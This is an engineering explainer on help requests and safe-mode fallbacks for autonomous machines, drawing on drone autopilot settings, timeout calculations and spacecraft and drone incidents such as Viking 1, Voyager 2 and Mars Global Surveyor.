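# Asking for help and falling back to a safe mode: design rules for autonomous systems that fail or lose contact

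## What the two rules say and which failures they address

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for some time without a human directing each one. Spacecraft, drones, driverless cars and AI software agents all fit that description to some degree. All of them eventually run into problems they cannot handle alone, and engineers have two standard rules for those situations. The system can send a help request, a message that asks a human for information, a decision or a takeover. If no usable answer comes in time, it can enter a safe mode, a predefined way of operating that brings it into a condition where risk stays acceptably low until help arrives.

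A survey drone shows how the rules fit together. Suppose a pilot has sent one over a field to take photographs. It has two radio links, one to the pilot's hand controller and another to a laptop that displays its status. Halfway through the job the hand controller's link drops. Going by PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a manual page for a widely used open-source autopilot, a typical setup then runs through six steps:

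1. Detect the trouble. The autopilot measures the time since the last signal from the hand controller and, after a timeout, treats the link as lost.
2. Ask. A warning goes to the laptop over the link that still works.
3. Wait. The drone hovers for a set number of seconds, which gives the pilot a chance to notice and to override the autopilot by switching flight mode.
4. Fall back. If the pilot does nothing and the link stays dead, the drone flies to its stored home position.
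5. Hold. It lands there, switches off its motors and stays put.
6. Hand back to a human. The pilot finds out what went wrong, and has to arm the motors again before the drone can fly.

If the laptop's link had dropped as well, the warning would have reached nobody, and the hover would only have given the radios time to recover. So the fallback has to work even when asking is impossible. With that in mind, the rules are:

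- Help rule: when the machine detects a problem that it cannot resolve, it sends a help request to a human who can act on it, and keeps the risk low while it waits.
- Fallback rule: if no usable answer arrives within a set time, or if the problem leaves no time or no means to ask, the machine enters a safe mode that its designers chose in advance, and stays there until a human releases it.

Under the fallback rule, designers make the hard choice of response in advance, with weeks to think and colleagues to object, and the machine only has to carry it out. This is the rule's main advantage. Its weakness is that the designers have to guess what the machine's surroundings will be when the response is needed. A help request brings in someone who can judge the actual situation, but it requires a link, a free operator and some time.

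### Fail-safe, fail-operational and fail-deadly

Engineers distinguish a fault from a failure. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) takes both definitions from a road-vehicle safety standard. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail, and a failure is the end of the part's intended behaviour. For example, a cracked solder joint in a radio is a fault, which leads to a failure if the crack opens and the radio goes silent.

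A system is fail-safe if failure leads to a harmless state. An electric steering motor that drops to zero torque when its electronics break is fail-safe because it stops pushing the wheels. *§ 62.30-1 Failsafe*, a United States rule for ships in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires designers to work out the state with the "least critical consequence" for each subsystem, system or vessel. It makes sense to do this at each level because a state that is harmless for a part can be disastrous for the whole, as when a helicopter's motor stops in flight.

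A fail-operational system still works well enough after a failure to continue its task. Automatic landing is the usual example. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General*, part of the European Union's certification rules for landing in poor visibility, covers aircraft whose landing system also controls the rudder pedals. Manufacturers should show that if any single engine fails at any point down to touchdown, such an aircraft can complete an automatic landing without the pilot taking over.

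A fail-deadly system takes the dangerous action when it receives no signal. The best-known case is a Soviet nuclear command system, which Blair (1993) described in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* from interviews with people who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the general staff would activate the system by radio. If its instruments then registered a break in communications with the general staff and also detected nuclear explosions nearby, it would form a launch order and pass it to rockets that relayed it to the missiles. Once communications were lost, no one had a chance to refuse the launch. In a later account from Gizmodo, however, a person in an underground bunker takes the final step. The designers wanted an enemy to gain nothing by killing the commanders. The danger is that a malfunction can look like an attack, and RAND treats a false indication of attack from this system as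 one of three main pathways to an unintended nuclear conflict.

For everything except the fail-deadly case, Stolte and colleagues offer a precise test. Let f stand for the set of faults present at a given moment. They define the system's operability o(f) as follows:

- o(f) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still does its specified job;
- o(f) = 0 if the system is in a safe state but has stopped doing the job;
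- o(f) = −1 otherwise.

A value of 0 means fail-safe and a value of −1 means fail-unsafe. A system with a value of 1 is fail-operational if it performs at or above its normal level, and fail-degraded if it performs below that level. This definition of fail-operational is stricter than common usage. Some writers in the surveyed literature applied the term to a system that kept just enough function to reach a stop.

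Their worked example is a car with electronic steering and two steering motors, A and B. A fault forces motor A to zero torque, so motor A is fail-safe. If motor B can supply the full range of torque the steering needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B can supply only part of the range, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. Each label therefore applies to a system only for a particular set of faults. This makes it hard to call a whole machine fail-safe, because ten possible faults can combine in 1,023 ways. Car engineers regularly assume that only one fault occurs at a time.

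### Off switches and reduced operation

An off switch needs a human to operate it, so it is not a true fallback. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by the British air accident investigators (AAIB), describes a demonstration flight at Goodwood Aerodrome in England in July 2019, when a 95 kg drone stopped responding to its pilot in front of about 200 guests. Its only programmed response to a lost link was to level the aircraft and keep the motors at the last throttle command. It had no satellite positioning and no way to return home. A colleague of the pilot tried the kill switch by sending a command from a laptop, but it had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, until its battery ran down and it crashed 40 metres from occupied houses.

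The kill switch had two weaknesses that a designer could have seen in the plans. Its radio link ran one way, so nobody could know whether it worked until they needed it. The AAIB also found that the designers had wired its relay so that the flight controller kept running if the kill switch lost power. When that happened, the aircraft flew on. The opposite wiring would have stopped the motors, which is also unsafe over a crowd.

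An off switch that works by radio fails when the radio fails, but a fallback on board can still work. After an accident with a camera drone in Sydney in January 2021, Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, said that once a drone has lost its signal, built-in features such as an automatic return home are the last remaining control against a fly-away.

In graceful degradation, the machine carries on with its job but does it less well. Stolte and colleagues give the example of the limp-home mode in cars with combustion engines, which lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed, whereas a safe mode would end the trip. Designers often combine the two, and a good machine will degrade for as long as that is safe before it stops. Some researchers, however, use "graceful degradation" for the whole process of failing safely and handing control to a human.

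### Six kinds of failure

The two rules cover different ground, and each works only if certain things are in place beforehand.

| Failure | Which rule addresses it | What the rule presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Fallback rule. The help rule applies only if another link survives. | A timeout that detects the silence, and a safe mode that needs no link and uses correct stored data |
| Failed sensor | Help rule if there is time, otherwise fallback rule | A second sensor or a plausibility check that exposes the fault, and a fallback that does not need the broken sensor |
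| Crashed computer | Fallback rule | Separate hardware, such as a watchdog timer or a backup controller, that does not crash with the main computer |
| Unfamiliar situation | Help rule, with the machine slowed or stopped while it waits | Some signal that the machine is out of its depth, and a human who gets enough information to answer |
| Exhausted power | Fallback rule, started early | A sound estimate of the energy left, and enough of it to reach the safe state |
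| Hostile interference | Fallback rule, and help rule if the human's answer is genuine | A safe mode that does not hand the opponent what they want, and a way to recognise false signals |

Timing matters most for the failure in the power row, because the fallback itself uses energy. PX4 can trigger an automatic return by comparing the battery's remaining flight time with the time needed to get home, including climb, descent, landing and a margin, so a drone far from home turns back earlier than one nearby.

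A fallback for failed sensors usually needs sensors too. When a drone on automatic flight loses its position estimate, PX4 tries fallbacks that need progressively less position information. Returning home needs a valid global position, a controlled landing needs only a local estimate, and with no estimate at all the drone just descends. PX4 can also detect a fault by comparing two satellite receivers. By default, it looks for a difference of more than 5 metres horizontally or 10 metres vertically that lasts at least 2 seconds in flight. The comparison alone does not show which receiver is faulty, so if the owner has chosen "return" as the response, the drone navigates by a position that may be wrong.

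### Failures that the machine does not detect

Every row of the table begins with detection. If nothing on board detects a problem, the machine won't ask for help or start a fallback, however well its designers chose those responses. A fallback can also start on time and still go wrong because nobody noticed an error in the data it uses.

In September 2016, a 25 kg unmanned helicopter lost its data link at Ballina, on the coast of New South Wales, after about seven minutes of manual flight. According to ATSB's *Loss of control involving remotely piloted aircraft Pulse Aerospace Vapor 55* (2017), it switched to its "home" mode as designed and set off for its stored home position. But while preparing the map, the pilot had given one reference point a latitude in the northern hemisphere, the software's default, which moved the home position about 1,200 km north, into the Coral Sea. The operator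 never found the aircraft. The helicopter could fly for at most 60 minutes, so it would have needed a speed of 1,200 km/h to get there. Comparing the distance with the helicopter's endurance would have exposed the mistake, but nothing on board did this. ATSB noted that one screen of the ground software did show the planned distance and time, but the operator's pre-flight checks did not include that screen.

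A fallback can also be missing without anyone knowing. The battery-based return described above never triggers if the autopilot has no estimate of remaining flight time, and PX4 gives no warning of this. The estimate is missing, for example, if the owner leaves the battery's capacity at its default value, "not set". The owner then has only the cruder fallback that reacts to battery level.

In one case involving driverless cars, the behaviour itself was the fault. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) cites a recall by the robotaxi company Waymo, which a US regulator disclosed in December 2025, over a software issue that could make its cars pass stopped school buses. If the software classes this as ordinary driving, nothing prompts the car to ask for help or pull over.

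Better detection helps only up to a point, and some safety rules assume that certain failures will stay hidden. *49 C.F.R. Appendix C to Part 236*, a US federal regulation on railway signalling, covers undetected failures that are dangerous only in combination with another failure. The equipment must detect the later failure and reach a known safe state before wrongly activating anything. If a credible failure can cause a hazard alone, the equipment must detect that failure and reach a known safe state in the same way.

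The remaining remedy is to let people intervene without being asked. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) argue that an autonomous system may not detect that it needs help, so it should be built to accept help it hasn't requested. A passer-by should be able to warn a driverless car of danger ahead, and a control centre should be able to overrule or stop it. For a machine stuck out of radio contact, they suggest a printed sticker that identifies it, so that whoever finds it can tell the owner.

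### How designers have worded the rules

Marron and colleagues propose design principles for events that nobody predicted. They think such events are unavoidable, partly because people invent new objects after a machine has shipped and partly because owners take machines to places the developers never studied. They recommend programming general reactions in advance, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Designers separately define what counts as not understanding and what slowing down means for a given machine. On a highway, slowing down may mean a lower speed, and on a factory floor it may mean an immediate stop, which comes close to the fallback rule.

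For help requests, the paper lists questions that a designer has to settle. The designer must decide whether the machine should contact a human or another machine, and whether the helper should be in a remote control centre or physically close. The other questions are what skills the helper needs, what information the machine should send, and which interfaces it must have for the helper to act. These are good questions, and most are easy to forget until the first real emergency. But the list doesn't cover how long to wait or what to do if nobody replies. The principles came from discussions with scientists and professionals and a workshop for students, and the paper does not test them on a working system.

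Dai and colleagues propose that AI agents running business operations get more autonomy only when each safety property has a measurable signal for detecting problems, a control action specified in advance as the fallback, and a clearly assigned person to ask for help.

Actual specifications are patchier. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers, and sorted them into 21 kinds. Their sample for "Robot Safe Mode", from a NASA standard, requires the machine to "take protective action", such as a protective stop, or "request that the operator safely take control" when conditions exceed its safety threshold. Because of the "or", a robot could satisfy the literal wording by asking the operator to take control and then waiting forever. The description of a neighbouring category, "Safety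 State Preservation", partly closes this gap by requiring the robot to stay in a safe state and alert the operator if a handover to the human fails. Another sample allows autonomous operation to resume after a detected failure only once it has been deliberately restarted from outside the shared workspace.

Mavridou and colleagues then tried their categories on a separate set of 448 requirements from 19 sources. Four concerned override and shut-down, three concerned starting or restarting the system, one concerned recovery from failure, and none required a decision aid to tell its operator when a problem is beyond it. The researchers call the scarcity of these four kinds a genuine specification gap. They do not include safe modes in this gap, though only eight requirements concerned them. But they had already discarded 375 of 823 candidate statements for describing machines that act alone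 or otherwise falling outside teamwork. A machine falls back to a safe mode on its own, so the discarded statements may include more safe-mode requirements. This is a weaker explanation for the scarcity of override and restart requirements, which involve a human by definition.

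## How a machine decides that it has lost contact

A machine can only infer that it has lost contact from how long it has received nothing. It may be unable to tell whether the operator had no reason to send anything, the link failed in one direction or both, or its own receiver broke.

Spacecraft often receive no signal from Earth for harmless reasons. By 1981 Viking 1, a NASA lander that had reached Mars in 1976, was a low-priority mission with roughly one chance a week to exchange data with Earth. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) lists 48 such chances that year, of which the ground stations scheduled only 31. Twelve of the others went to the Voyager, Pioneer and Helios spacecraft. The only dish powerful enough to send commands to the two Voyager probes is in Canberra, and NASA planned to take it out of service for most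 of the period from May 2025 to February 2026.

A failure in one direction is confusing because the two ends of the link receive different information. If a drone's transmitter fails, the pilot's screen goes blank even though the drone still receives commands and flies normally. If its receiver fails, the pilot still gets healthy data, but the drone doesn't respond to commands. Operators can also misread silence. Voyager 1 briefly dropped out of contact in October 2024, apparently because its own fault protection had switched off one of its two radio transmitters, according to NASA.

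### Heartbeats and timeouts

With a heartbeat, the operator's station sends a short message at regular intervals even when there is nothing to report, so silence is no longer normal. A simple version with one heartbeat a second and a five-second timeout works like this:

1. The station sends a numbered heartbeat every second.
2. Whenever one arrives, the machine sets a clock back to zero and replies with the number it received.
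3. If a heartbeat or two go missing, the clock climbs to two or three seconds until the next one resets it. Nothing else happens.
4. If the clock reaches five seconds, the machine treats the link as lost and starts its fallback.
5. The station runs a similar clock on the replies and alerts the operator if they stop.

If only the machine's transmitter fails, heartbeats keep arriving and its clock never runs out, so the machine does not detect that the operator can no longer see what it is doing. To prevent this, the station can include in each heartbeat the number of the last reply it received. When that number stops rising, the machine can work out that its replies are not getting through.

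A heartbeat shows that the radio and the station's software are working, but the software will keep sending heartbeats after the pilot has left the room. A design that relies on someone paying attention needs a signal that only a person can give, such as a button press every few minutes.

### How long to wait

A short timeout produces false alarms, and a long one leaves the machine running longer without control. The size of the trade-off depends on how the link behaves.

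Suppose a drone's link drops out ten times an hour and the dropouts last 2 seconds on average. Suppose also that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which short dropouts are common and long ones quickly become rare. The chance that a dropout lasts longer than T seconds is then e^(−T/2). Every dropout that outlasts the timeout sets off a false alarm, so:

false alarms per hour = 10 × e^(−T/2)

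| Timeout | False alarms per hour | Average flying time between them | Distance covered at 15 m/s before the drone reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.82 | 1.2 hours | 75 m |
| 10 s | 0.07 | 15 hours | 150 m |
| 20 s | 0.0005 | 2,200 hours | 300 m |

Each 4.6 seconds added to the timeout cuts false alarms to a tenth but lets the drone fly another 69 metres before it responds to a lost link. A designer who will accept one false alarm in 1,000 flying hours needs a timeout of 18.4 seconds, during which the drone covers 276 metres. That distance may be acceptable over farmland but far too long next to an airport.

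This calculation assumes that dropout lengths follow an exponential distribution, which may not hold for long dropouts because a hill blocks a radio signal for as long as the drone is behind it. If one dropout in twenty averages 30 seconds and the rest still average 2, a 20-second timeout gives 0.26 false alarms an hour, or about one every four hours instead of one every 2,200. Designers therefore need to measure the rare long dropouts on the routes they intend to fly, because they can infer very little about them from the average length.

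### Holding position first

The PX4 autopilot softens the trade-off by dividing its reaction into a mild step and a stronger one, each with its own delay. The first delay runs from the last signal that the drone received from the pilot's hand controller. PX4's manual says to keep this one short, because until it runs out the drone flies on with the last stick position. (The drone at Goodwood did much the same with its throttle, and had no timeout to stop it.)

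By default, the drone then waits a second time before it acts. The survey drone spent this wait hovering before it flew home, while a fixed-wing drone circles. The owner can lengthen the wait for long-range flights, where brief losses of contact are common, or set it to zero so that the drone acts at once.

With the numbers from the example, a first timeout of 5 seconds and a hold of 15 seconds would stop the drone after 75 metres plus its braking distance. It would pause needlessly about 0.8 times an hour but abandon its job needlessly only once in 2,200 hours. The first timeout can be short because a false alarm only makes the drone hover for a few seconds.

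During the hold, the pilot can override the autopilot only by switching flight modes, and moving the sticks has no effect. A pilot who didn't know this could move the sticks, see no reaction and wrongly conclude that the link was still down.

Holding position uses battery, requires a position estimate, and may leave the drone somewhere awkward. It also requires the drone to detect that the controller's signal has gone. According to PX4's manual, owners may have to configure both the autopilot and the radio receiver before the drone can do this.

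### The command-loss timer

One heartbeat a second makes no sense for a probe at Saturn. A radio signal takes more than an hour to get there, and many missions share the few antennas that can send it. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of the agency's planetary missions, use a command-loss timer instead. Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, describes the one on Cassini, which reached Saturn in 2004:

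1. The timer counts down in seconds from a starting value of several days. Any command from Earth restarts it.
2. If it reaches zero, the software assumes that a fault has left the spacecraft unable to receive commands.
3. The spacecraft switches to a spare oscillator and enters safe mode, which also puts the radio into a known configuration. It then waits 15 hours for a command.
4. If none arrives, it starts swapping radio units for their spares and changing antennas, one group of changes at a time. It waits five to seven hours after each group, which leaves time for at least two round trips of a radio signal.
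5. After about 5 days and 20 hours, it switches to its spare main computer, which runs the same sequence again.
6. The cycle repeats until a command gets through. The spacecraft then restarts the timer and keeps the configuration in which the command arrived.

The assumption in step 2 will sometimes be wrong. Morgan's list of reasons for a lost uplink includes broken ground antennas and radio interference, which swaps on board cannot fix. The assumption is still sensible, because faults on board are the only ones the spacecraft can do anything about. If the trouble is on Earth, the swaps achieve nothing but probably do little harm.

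Morgan's earlier paper, *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, describes the timer as a "persistence filter", a delay that keeps a passing disturbance from triggering a response. According to the paper, JPL's other automatic responses disable themselves after running to the end, so that a false alarm cannot keep them going forever. The command-loss response never disables itself, because the spacecraft could then stay out of reach permanently.

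Cassini's record suggests that a timer of several days rarely goes off by mistake. Morgan lists six occasions between the launch in 1997 and late 2010 when the spacecraft went into safe mode, with causes ranging from operator errors to cosmic rays, but none of them command loss. The record therefore also provides little evidence of how well the full sequence of swaps would have worked in a real emergency.

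The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit that advises the government on space systems, sets a general requirement that a spacecraft be able to establish contact after a fault in its main receiving path. Its examples include spare receivers, antennas that work in all directions and slower data rates. These are useful as long as the original fault does not disable them too.

### Viking 1, 1982

Viking 1 had very few alternatives left by 1982. One of its two receivers had failed. The other was permanently connected to the high-gain antenna, a dish that had to point at Earth, and lost its lock on the signal whenever its case warmed above 25 °C. The lander also transmitted through that dish. A stored program steered the dish using pointing data valid until 1994.

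The team saw the danger of losing the last receiver. In November 1981 an engineer, A. Britting Jr., proposed that the lander should transmit without a command if it had received nothing for eight transmission slots in a row, a period of 56 to 64 days. NASA required that the ground be able to switch a spacecraft's transmitter on and off, so the team needed a waiver. It got one and sent the program to Mars in January 1982. Eight was a good threshold because ordinary scheduling gaps would not have triggered it. The 1981 log that Mudgway reproduces has no more than four missed or failed contacts in a row.

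Meanwhile, three of the lander's four batteries were losing capacity, and a battery failure had already ended the mission of its twin. Experts recommended a new way of charging the batteries. According to Mudgway, a station in Australia sent the commands for the new method on 19 November 1982 (NASA gives 11 November as the date of the faulty command). The commands mistakenly assigned the new charging data to the part of the memory that held the antenna's pointing data. The lander stored it there, and the station never received the next transmission it expected.

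The project declared an emergency the following day. Engineers first suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch, and discovered the overwritten data about a week after the loss. They then simulated where the dish would point if its steering program read battery settings as angles. In the simulation, the dish swept past Earth only by chance, on particular days and at particular times. But they calculated that an 80 kW transmission would be strong enough to reach the receiver even through the edges of the antenna's pattern.

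Staff sent the long recovery command sequences by hand, and three times in early December they left out a required string of bits, which made the commands useless. On 11 December the ground transmitter kept failing, and only 36 of 60 planned commands went out. By February new software could send 30 commands every 20 minutes. The team used it to restart the lander's computer, and later tried the spare transmitter chain and drove the dish to its mechanical limits to realign it. No signal came back, and the mission ended in March 1983.

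The automatic transmission did not help either. According to Mudgway's log, the team listened for it on 3 February, and the 11 February entry notes that one should have occurred by then even if the lander had received no commands. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) instead gives 5 May as the first possible date. JPL did not explain the difference, but a later date would make sense if some of the February commands had arrived and restarted the count.

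Britting's program was designed to handle a dead receiver, but it relied on the dish being pointed correctly. The faulty command disrupted the pointing, so it may have cut off both reception and the automatic transmission. A spare copy of the pointing data, with a rule to reload it after eight silent slots, might have saved the lander. But nobody knows whether pointing was the only problem. The engineers also considered whether the low-voltage switch had turned off the computer, in which case no onboard program would have run.

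### Voyager 2, 2023

Voyager 2 lost contact through a similar mistake. JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023) describes how planned commands sent on 21 July accidentally turned the probe's antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. At 19.9 billion kilometres, that was enough to stop commands from reaching the probe and data from reaching the ground.

Voyager 2's fallback was already scheduled. The spacecraft resets its orientation several times a year to keep its antenna pointed at Earth, and the next reset was due on 15 October, 86 days after the error. A scheduled reset requires no timeout or diagnosis because it happens whether or not anything is wrong, but the wait for it can last months.

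The team regained contact sooner than that. By 1 August NASA had used several antennas to pick up the probe's carrier signal, the plain radio wave on which a spacecraft sends its data. The signal, which Scientific American (2023) called a "heartbeat", was too faint for anyone to extract data from it, but it confirmed that the probe was still operating. The Canberra station then sent what JPL called an interstellar "shout", a command to turn the antenna back towards Earth. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the controllers waited 37 hours in total to learn that it had worked. NASA began receiving data again on 4 August.

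The October reset was not needed to restore contact, but it was a fallback, since JPL expected contact to resume in October if the shout failed. Voyager 2 also has to be ready to lose commands from Earth permanently, because one of its receivers failed in 1978 and the other is damaged. The mission's *Voyager 30 Year Plan* provides for a stored sequence that would keep the spacecraft operating if it could no longer receive commands.

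### When contact returns

A machine that resumes its job as soon as the signal returns can switch repeatedly between its job and its safe mode. A drone at the edge of radio range might turn for home, regain the link after 50 metres, turn back to its task and lose the link again. Designers can avoid this by requiring a period of steady heartbeats before the machine resumes, or by leaving the decision to a person.

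If a satellite positioning fault clears while a drone running PX4 is still holding, the drone continues its mission. Once it has started to return or land, it keeps doing so even if the fault clears. This rule seems right for lost links too. Little has changed after a short hover, but a drone halfway home has used battery and left its task, and the pilot is better placed than the drone to decide what it should do next.

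On Cassini, regaining contact and resuming work were separate steps. A single command was enough to stop the spacecraft from swapping its radios, but the ground team still had to diagnose the fault and restore normal operations.

The machine also has to check that a command comes from its operator. This authentication usually relies on a secret key that both sides hold. The sender uses the key to calculate a short code from each message, and the machine repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. A counter in each message lets the machine reject an old command that someone has recorded and sent again. Only messages that pass these checks should restart a timeout or end a fallback. Otherwise, a stranger with a transmitter could keep the machine running long after its operator had lost contact with it.

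The Aerospace Corporation also suggests monitoring the strength of the incoming signal and the number of commands received and rejected for signs of malicious activity. If a link comes back after a long silence with a burst of rejected commands, that is a good reason for the machine to stay in its fallback. But strict checking will also reject the real operator if a fault corrupts the key or the counter on board, so designers need a secure way to restore them.

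The faulty commands sent to Viking 1 and Voyager 2 came from their real operators, so authentication would not have stopped them. Making changes to the radio or antenna provisional protects better against such mistakes, because the machine restores the old settings unless a further command arrives within a set time. This could have turned Voyager 2 back towards Earth within days. It would have been harder to apply to Viking 1, because the engineers thought they were only changing how the batteries charged.

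## What makes a state safe

A machine that has lost contact, or has broken down in some other way, needs somewhere to go. A state is safe only if it meets four conditions:

1. The machine can reach it from where it is, using only the parts that still work.
2. The machine can stay there until help arrives.
3. Neither the state nor the way into it endangers anybody else.
4. Humans can still get to the machine, by radio or in person, to find out what went wrong and release it.

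A fallback can meet three of these conditions and still end in a loss. Flying home and landing was a sound plan for the helicopter at Ballina, but its stored home position was about 1,200 km away.

### What a spacecraft switches off

Stopping work is relatively safe for a probe between planets because it coasts without its engine, draws power from sunlight and has nobody nearby to hurt. Its designers can therefore concentrate on preserving the probe and keeping it in contact.

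JPL's *Orbiter Puts Itself Into Precautionary Mode* describes safe mode as the precaution a spacecraft is programmed to take when it has no more specific response to a condition. Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter entered safe mode, without first identifying the cause, after its computer rebooted while it was behind Mars. Engineers could say only that the trigger lasted between 200 nanoseconds and 41 seconds. One possible cause was a cosmic ray that falsified a voltage reading for 9 microseconds.

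A spacecraft entering safe mode typically abandons its stored commands and switches off its science instruments and other non-essential systems. It keeps its temperature control, radio and orientation control running, because a tumbling spacecraft can overheat, freeze or lose sunlight on its solar panels. NASA's Jupiter probe Juno entered safe mode twice on 4 April 2025, about an hour before its 71st close pass of the planet and again 45 minutes after it. According to JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode*, the probe rebooted, turned off non-essential functions and pointed its antenna at Earth, as designed. As a result, its instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby.

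NASA's *Initialization*, a page of software design rules, defines the state that safe mode should produce. In that state, the spacecraft's temperature and orientation are stable, it takes in more power than it uses, it accepts commands and transmits a signal, and it needs no immediate command to stay healthy. The signal may be intermittent as long as its timing is predictable.

These aims can conflict, for example when the best orientation for cooling points the antenna away from Earth. NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995), which describes JPL's practice on missions such as Voyager and Cassini, therefore ranks them:

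1. a safe state for the hardware;
2. an uplink, which carries commands from Earth to the spacecraft;
3. a downlink, which carries data back.

A safe state protects the spacecraft's hardware first, then its uplink, then its downlink. Hardware comes first because the radio can't work if the spacecraft fails. The uplink comes before the downlink because engineers can still send commands to a spacecraft that has stopped transmitting, but can do little for one that can't receive them. Even when these priorities conflict, the spacecraft must provide an uplink in the long term.

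Both documents give about two weeks as the typical time the state should last. The software rules link this to the interval between contacts, and add that one missed contact should not be a reason to declare an emergency and take antenna time from other missions. They also require the spacecraft to handle another fault while it waits, since an operator's mistake may have put it into safe mode. The 1995 practice adds that entering a fault response by mistake must not create a hazard. After the response, the spacecraft should not resume a cancelled sequence on its own.

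A fault can damage what a system needs to enter safe mode. After Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter launched, engineers found that a solar flare could corrupt all the identical copies of its file system during aerobraking (dipping into the atmosphere to slow down). The orbiter might have needed those files to enter safe mode. Some missions carry a separate version of the flight software that can perform the minimum functions without a file system.

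### How often spacecraft need it

Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, analysed a database of 240 safe-mode entries from 21 interplanetary spacecraft, beginning with Galileo, which launched in 1989. They fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard curve in reliability work, to the time between entries. It gives the chance that the next entry has happened within t days as

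F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/θ)^β]

with a scale θ of about 228 days and a shape β of about 0.87. The average gap is then 245 days, or roughly three entries every two years. Cassini's record of six in its first 13 years was well below this, since at the average rate it would have had about 19.

A shape parameter below 1 means that the daily risk of entering safe mode is highest just after the previous entry and falls from then on. Half of the gaps between entries in the fitted curve are therefore shorter than 150 days, although the average is 245. The risk could be higher early on because engineers had not fully fixed the original problem, or because demanding phases of a mission cause several entries close together.

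Recovery took 56 hours on average, and in the models 72 to 75% of recoveries take no more than three days. A mixture of two curves fitted the recovery times better than a single curve. In the mixture, about 95% of recoveries take two days on average, and the remaining 5% cluster around nine days.

Two weeks therefore looks generous, and under the single recovery curve the chance of a longer recovery is only about 1 in 1,500. But NASA kept Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter in safe mode for 104 days, from 26 August to 8 December 2009, which would be almost impossible under the fitted curves. As with the radio dropouts in the drone example, most of the data is a poor guide to the rare long cases. The figures also assume that entries are independent, and they leave out spacecraft that never recovered, since those have no recovery time.

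Pujari and colleagues then simulated a six-year mission by a Mars orbiter with a ground contact every three days. They counted each outage from entry into safe mode until normal work resumed, including the wait for the next contact. At the 99.7th percentile, a single outage lasted about 13 days in two of their models and nearly 18 in the third. Some of that time falls after help has arrived, so two weeks is still sensible, but it leaves less margin than the 56-hour average suggests.

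### Mars Global Surveyor

Mars Global Surveyor had orbited Mars for much of a ten-year mission when its fallback killed it in November 2006. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by an internal review board, traces the loss to a correction that hardly mattered:

1. In September 2005 operators updated the direction in which the main antenna should point during emergencies. They sent the update to the two redundant control systems at different times and with slightly different precision.
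2. A later readout showed the mismatch, which had no practical effect. In June 2006 the team sent a correction, but to the wrong memory address. It disabled the limits on the solar panels' movement and corrupted the emergency pointing direction of the antenna.
3. Nothing happened for five months. On 2 November a routine command drove one solar panel against its mechanical stop.
4. The fault protection wrongly concluded that the panel's drive was stuck and put the spacecraft into its contingency mode.
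5. The orientation in that mode exposed one of the two batteries to direct sunlight, and the battery overheated.
6. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and cut off that battery's charging early on every orbit. The other battery could not carry the full load.
7. Both batteries ran flat, probably within 12 hours.

The corrupted antenna setting meanwhile pointed the dish away from Earth, so controllers could not see what was happening. Their last contact had shown alarms, but also a panel moving freely on its spare controller and no sign of immediate danger. Two hours later they found no signal. Radio science equipment on the ground had recorded a faint one within hours of the fault, but it was too weak for the main receivers, and the team found the recording only during the following week. NASA gave up trying to regain contact on 28 January 2007.

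The spacecraft reached its fallback state easily and endangered nobody. It failed the other two conditions because it could stay there for only half a day instead of two weeks, and humans could not contact it. It also broke the rule about false alarms by reporting a panel as stuck when it was not. JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* calls the causes likely, and nobody could inspect the hardware, but the sequence of events explains both the alarms and the loss of contact.

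As with Viking 1, a command went to the wrong part of the memory. The damage was harder to spot here because the spacecraft did not use the emergency settings until it was already in trouble. The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that these were not good enough to catch the errors. It also blamed the fault protection for putting the spacecraft in an orientation that could overheat a battery. Better data checks would have prevented this loss, but testing whether both batteries stayed cool in every contingency orientation would have exposed a weakness that any false alarm could trigger.

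NASA lost its Lewis satellite in 1997. Investigators blamed both a technical flaw in the safe mode of its attitude control and the operators, who relied on that unproven mode and didn't monitor the spacecraft adequately.

### Where a driverless car can stop

A car cannot coast for long, and it can easily hurt the people around it. J3016, the standard in which the engineering society SAE International defines levels of driving automation, calls a car's fallback state the minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The standard does not require the car to stop in a particular place. Depending on the failure, the car may stop in its current path, leave the traffic lane or even drive back to its depot.

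UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN vehicle forum had approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The rules exist as both a global technical regulation, which countries can write into their own law, and a parallel text, UN Regulation No. 185, which lets countries recognise one another's approvals. Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and they adopt it automatically after six months unless more than a fifth object.

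The UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks regulatory documents, summarises a May 2026 draft proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with a fallback to this condition. "Mitigated" is more accurate than "minimal", because a car stopped in a live traffic lane has reduced its risk but not necessarily minimised it.

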